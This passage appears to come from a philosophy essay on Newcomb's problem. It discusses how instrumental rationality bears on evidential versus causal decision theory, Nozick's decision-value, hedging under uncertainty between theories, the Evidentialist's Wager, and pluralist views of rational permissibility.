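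Agreeing on a definition of "means" would not settle what the agent should do. Schmidtz and Wright mention John Calvin's teaching that the devout go to heaven. If God's grace has already determined who will go, and devotion is only a side effect of grace, then devotion is not a means to heaven in Bedke's sense. A believer can accept that and still wonder whether to be devout. Similarly, an evidentialist could accept the causal theorist's definition and still conclude that an agent who wants money should sometimes not take the best means to it.

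A more modest norm does not mention causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that something has gone wrong if a person intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is infallible and that the agent intends to get the million. She believes that she will get it only if she intends to take one box, so she seems incoherent if she intends to take both. But she can also become coherent by giving up the intention to get the million. A two-boxer will say that the agent never had that intention, because she merely hopes that the million is there and intends only to take as much as she can of whatever is there.

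### Whether the two sides want different things

Perhaps one-boxers and two-boxers are each taking the best means to different ends, like the patients who disagreed about an operation. One-boxers might want to be among the people who get rich, for example, and two-boxers might want to take all the money available. The instrumentalist could then approve of both without having to decide between them.

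The story rules this out by stipulating that the agent cares only about money. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that we should assign outcomes the same values under evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT). A decision theory takes an agent's values and beliefs as given and tells her how to act. Both theories rank $1,001,000 above $1,000,000 and $1,000 above nothing, and they differ only in the probabilities they use.

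A real difference in ends would also tend to remove the disagreement. If the agent valued leaving the $1,000 behind at $1,500 for its own sake, CDT would favour one-boxing by $500, and nearly everyone would agree that the agent should one-box.

People do value some acts in this way. Nozick's lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, which he reworked for *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), discusses a dieter who adopts the principle of never eating snacks between meals. If she eats one snack, that is evidence that she will eat more. It also makes her more likely to do so, because it weakens the principle and may discourage her. Nozick thinks that, because she has adopted the principle, one snack also stands for all the snacks it forbids, and she can count their disutility against that one.

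Nozick uses the term "symbolic utility" for the value an act has because of what it stands for. His examples include people who risked their lives in duels for honour. He also suggests that some anti-drug measures symbolise reducing drug use, which would explain why people cling to them despite strong evidence that they don't work. Barron (2001), in *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility*, gives the example of a hunter in the film *Quest for Fire* who looks back at a valley where his band has had bad luck and kicks turf towards it. His enemies can't see him and his companions learn nothing from the kick, but he has a reason to do it.

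Someone might leave the $1,000 because doing so symbolizes freedom from greed. That would be a perfectly good reason, but the evidentialist would leave the money even if the act meant nothing to her, because people who leave it nearly always find $1 million.

### Nozick's weighted sum

In the 1993 book, Nozick proposed that a rational agent should take all three connections into account by maximising what he called decision-value:

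DV(A) = W꜀ × U(A) + Wₑ × V(A) + Wₛ × S(A),

where U is causal expected utility, V is news value, S is symbolic utility, and the W's are weights. According to Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of the book, he combined the theories because he thought nobody could be completely confident in either solution to Newcomb's problem. MacAskill and colleagues add that he took both theories to have genuine force, and that his weights measure this force and not how confident anyone is.

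If leaving the $1,000 has no symbolic value and the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential part of the sum favours one box by $979,000 and the causal part favours two by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher decision-value when

979,000 × Wₑ > 1,000 × W꜀,

that is, when the evidential weight is more than 1/979 of the causal weight. An agent who gives CDT 99.8% of the weight and EDT 0.2% should take one box.

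The verdict depends on K, the amount in the transparent box. The evidential part favours one-boxing by $980,000 − K, and the causal part favours two-boxing by K. If the two weights add up to 1, one-boxing is ahead as long as K is less than $980,000 × Wₑ.

| Evidential weight | Take one box if the transparent box holds less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $980 |
| 1% | $9,800 |
| 10% | $98,000 |
| 50% | $490,000 |
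| 90% | $882,000 |

This fits the way many people react. Someone who happily leaves $1 behind may hesitate to leave $1,000 and refuse to leave $900,000, although under CDT they should take both boxes every time, and under EDT they should take only one whenever the amount is below $980,000.

We could use the table to measure a person's weights. If she switches to two boxes at $98,000, she is choosing as if she gave EDT a weight of 10%. This describes her choices but gives no reason to think that 10% is right, and another person who switches at $9,800 could defend her own weights equally well. Kment's hybrid theory takes its proportions from the agent's credence that the facts determine her act. Nozick's theory has no such source, so two agents with the same ends and beliefs can reach opposite answers by giving the theories different weights.

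The sum can also recommend a bad act because one of its parts does. John, the kidnapped prisoner, could pay $1 to make red lights less alarming, which lowered his credence that he faced torture by 3.3 percentage points. If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, the evidential part of the sum values this change at about $33,000. The sum then recommends paying if the evidential part has a weight above roughly 0.003%. An agent who gives EDT enough weight to take one box in the standard problem will also pay.

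In *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, Cooper (2008) thinks decision-value should replace expected utility as the central idea of decision theory, and that expected utility is a good enough approximation when symbolic utility is not at stake. That may be right about cases where symbolic value matters, such as duels and diets. But Newcomb's problem shows that even when no symbolic value is at stake, there are two versions of expected utility to choose between.

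### Being unsure which theory is right

The weights would have an obvious source if they were the agent's credences in the theories. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that a decision theory should account for uncertainty about decision theory itself. One way is to choose the option with the highest meta expected value, which is the average of the option's values under the different theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory.

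MacAskill argues that this makes sense of a pattern in people's reactions. Most people think that an agent should smoke if smoking is harmless, as a causal theorist would, but should not press the button that kills all psychopaths, which she would press if she went by CDT and her initial credences. Suppose that an agent has a credence of 80% in CDT and 20% in EDT. With the numbers used for these cases earlier, including the naive version of EDT for smoking, her options come out as follows:

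| | CDT | EDT | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −25 | −37 | −27.4 |
| Abstain | −35 | −23 | −32.6 |
| Press the button | 8.9 | −94.5 | −11.8 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should smoke and not press the button, as most people think. Her reluctance to press it is then no evidence against CDT, because even someone who thinks CDT is probably true should be reluctant to press it when EDT gives pressing such a low value. MacAskill therefore concludes that his proposal supports the causal approach.

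MacAskill and colleagues give further arguments for hedging in this way. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $980,000. The two options are then worth the same according to EDT, while two-boxing is better by $980,000 according to CDT. So even an agent who is 90% confident in EDT should surely take both boxes.

In another of their examples, the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Before choosing, the agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. If CDT is correct, she would do better to take both boxes without buying the book, and if EDT is correct, she would do better to take one box without buying it. So buying the book is irrational under either theory, but with lives at stake it seems reckless not to buy it.

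The argument from the book is the stronger of the two, because it does not depend on how people feel about particular sums of money. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT. But people who suspected that their choice influenced the prediction would behave the same way, even if they were certain of CDT, and earlier experiments suggested that many people suspect this.

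### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill's proposal was supposed to favour the causal approach, but he and his colleagues later used it to argue that an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should usually act as EDT recommends. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of the cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. On the evidential calculation, taking one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On the causal calculation, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking one.

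An agent who is 99% confident in CDT would take both boxes, since 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. But the universe is very large, and it probably contains many other agents who think somewhat as she does and face similar choices. Her taking one box is evidence that they do too, so the lives they would save also count under EDT, but not under CDT, because she has no influence on the other agents. The evidential stakes have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to make one-boxing the better hedge. If her choice changes each agent's probability of one-boxing by only 1 percentage point, 1,025 such agents are enough.

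The argument needs some way to compare the stakes across theories, and the shared values for outcomes provide one. With a single scale, the agent can weigh 8.8 lives against one. A critic might suspect that the scale favours EDT by design, but MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which it favours CDT. An agent could give $10,000 from one box and perhaps $20,000 from the other to a good charity, while her evil twin makes the same choice with half the money and gives it to a charity that undoes the good. The stakes are $10,000 for CDT and $4,800 for EDT.

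The argument also needs the agent to care about people she will never meet. An agent who wants only money for herself has no use for the doses that others hand out. (In the standard problem, she does not need the wager anyway, since hedging favours one box as soon as her credence in EDT exceeds about 0.1%.)

She also has to believe that agents who tend to choose as she does outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. If most tended to do the opposite, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, because her doing so would be evidence that the others take one. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups balanced exactly, and that an agent with no reason to think herself special should expect more agents like her.

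On one way of comparing infinite worlds, the wager succeeds in an infinite universe given any credence in EDT above zero, because the number of similar agents has no limit. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this way of comparing worlds has serious problems. The rule for hedging could require an agent to give up a dose of medicine for the sake of distant strangers, even if she is almost certain that her choice does nothing for them. A causal theorist may reasonably take this as a reason to distrust the rule.

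### A rule for choosing between the rules

The rule for hedging is itself a theory of what it is rational to do, and someone can be unsure about it too. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in CDT and faces the standard problem. If she maximises meta expected value, she takes one box. If she follows a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she acts on whichever theory she finds most credible, so she takes both boxes. She might assign credences to these two rules and hedge between them, but she would need a third rule to do so, and she could doubt that one as well.

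MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the purposes of their argument that it has a solution. She could stop at a level where all the rules she takes seriously give the same advice, but nothing guarantees that there is one, and My Favourite Theory remains an option at higher levels. If she stops at the second level without such agreement, a convinced two-boxer can ask why she did not stop at the first.

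It is also unclear in what sense she ought to hedge. When people are unsure about ethics, a philosopher can distinguish what they morally ought to do from what it is rational to do given their moral doubts. Here the disputed theories are about what is rational, so there is no obvious further standard to appeal to. MacAskill and colleagues leave the question open.

An instrumentalist therefore cannot use hedging as a neutral way to settle conflicts between EDT and CDT. She could still find it a sensible habit, especially when the choice matters very little according to one of the theories. But someone with the same ends, the same beliefs about the boxes and even the same credences in EDT and CDT could reject the habit without misunderstanding what it is to want money.

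### One correct theory, several permissible choices, or no fact

Some philosophers hold that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this seems to threaten the authority of morality, because someone could refuse to act morally without being irrational if acting morally would not serve their ends. The extent of this threat depends on which decision theory we accept. In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, even a twin who cares only about his own sentence may have to cooperate under EDT, but not under CDT.

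The simplest conclusion is that one theory is correct and people who follow the others are mistaken about what their ends require. Most philosophers in this dispute think so, though they disagree about which theory is correct. Instrumental rationality could still be the whole of practical rationality, but this claim would be less modest than it seemed. Part of its appeal was that people had only to be true to their own ends to be rational. If CDT is correct, a one-boxer violates a standard that she rejects and that neither her ends nor her other beliefs commit her to.

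The correct theory need not use a single formula. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, argues that no one quantity always makes an option rational. His argument uses the black and white boxes, where pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5 but makes the agent easier to predict. Spencer thinks she may use her left hand when all four options are available. But if she can no longer point to the black box, pointing to the white one with her right hand is certain to pay $5 more than pointing to it with her left, so he thinks she must use her right hand.

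No quantity like height could explain both verdicts. Whether one person is taller than another doesn't depend on who else is in the room, but here the left hand loses its advantage when other options disappear. Some theories, such as Wedgwood's, do let an option's score depend on what else is available. Spencer doubts that their defenders can explain why someone who cares only about results should care about such a score.

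Spencer proposes instead that an agent should use the best quantity that can guide her in her situation. Actual value would be best, but she usually does not know it. Causal expected utility comes next, but it can guide her only if its recommendations are stable, in the sense that Spencer and Wells used to separate Newcomb's problem from the Frustrater. So she must take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but may need a different quantity in the Frustrater. Spencer's pluralism therefore rules out one-boxing, as CDT does, and he holds that there is always a definite fact about which options are permissible.

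On a more permissive view, one-boxing and two-boxing would both be rational. This would explain why informed people disagree, and an instrumentalist might like it because it adds no standard beyond the agent's ends. But she could not then advise an agent who asks which to choose. In most choices where either option is permissible, such as between two equally good roads, the options are about equally good by a shared measure. Here, two measures rank the options in opposite orders. If instrumental rationality were all there was to practical rationality, nothing else could help the agent choose between the measures, and the selfish twin could cooperate or not without being irrational.

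In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales argues that the notion of rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that EDT and CDT are each based on one way of making it precise, or "sharpening" it. Similarly, the word "tall" has no exact boundary, and several exact boundaries would be compatible with how we use it. One-boxing is permissible on the evidential sharpening and impermissible on the causal one, so on his view there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permissible. The permissive view, by contrast, holds that one-boxing is definitely permissible.

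An agent still has to act, and Bales (2018) asks how a verdict of indeterminacy could guide her. A natural rule is that she may choose any option that at least one sharpening permits, since anyone who criticised her would have to favour another sharpening. Bales finds the rule compelling but thinks it has a counterexample. To see how the rule could go wrong, suppose one option is worth 100 by EDT and 0 by CDT, a second is worth 0 by EDT and 100 by CDT, and a third is worth 99 by both. The rule excludes the third because neither sharpening permits it, yet it looks like the sensible choice for someone who thinks that neither theory is the whole truth. Allowing it would require comparing values across the theories, which brings back the dispute about how to weigh them.

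If Bales is right, instrumental rationality could still be the whole of practical rationality, but practical rationality would then give no definite answer in some high-stakes cases. There would be no fact about whether the selfish twin is irrational to betray his partner, so neither he nor a moralist who objects could claim that reason supports their side.
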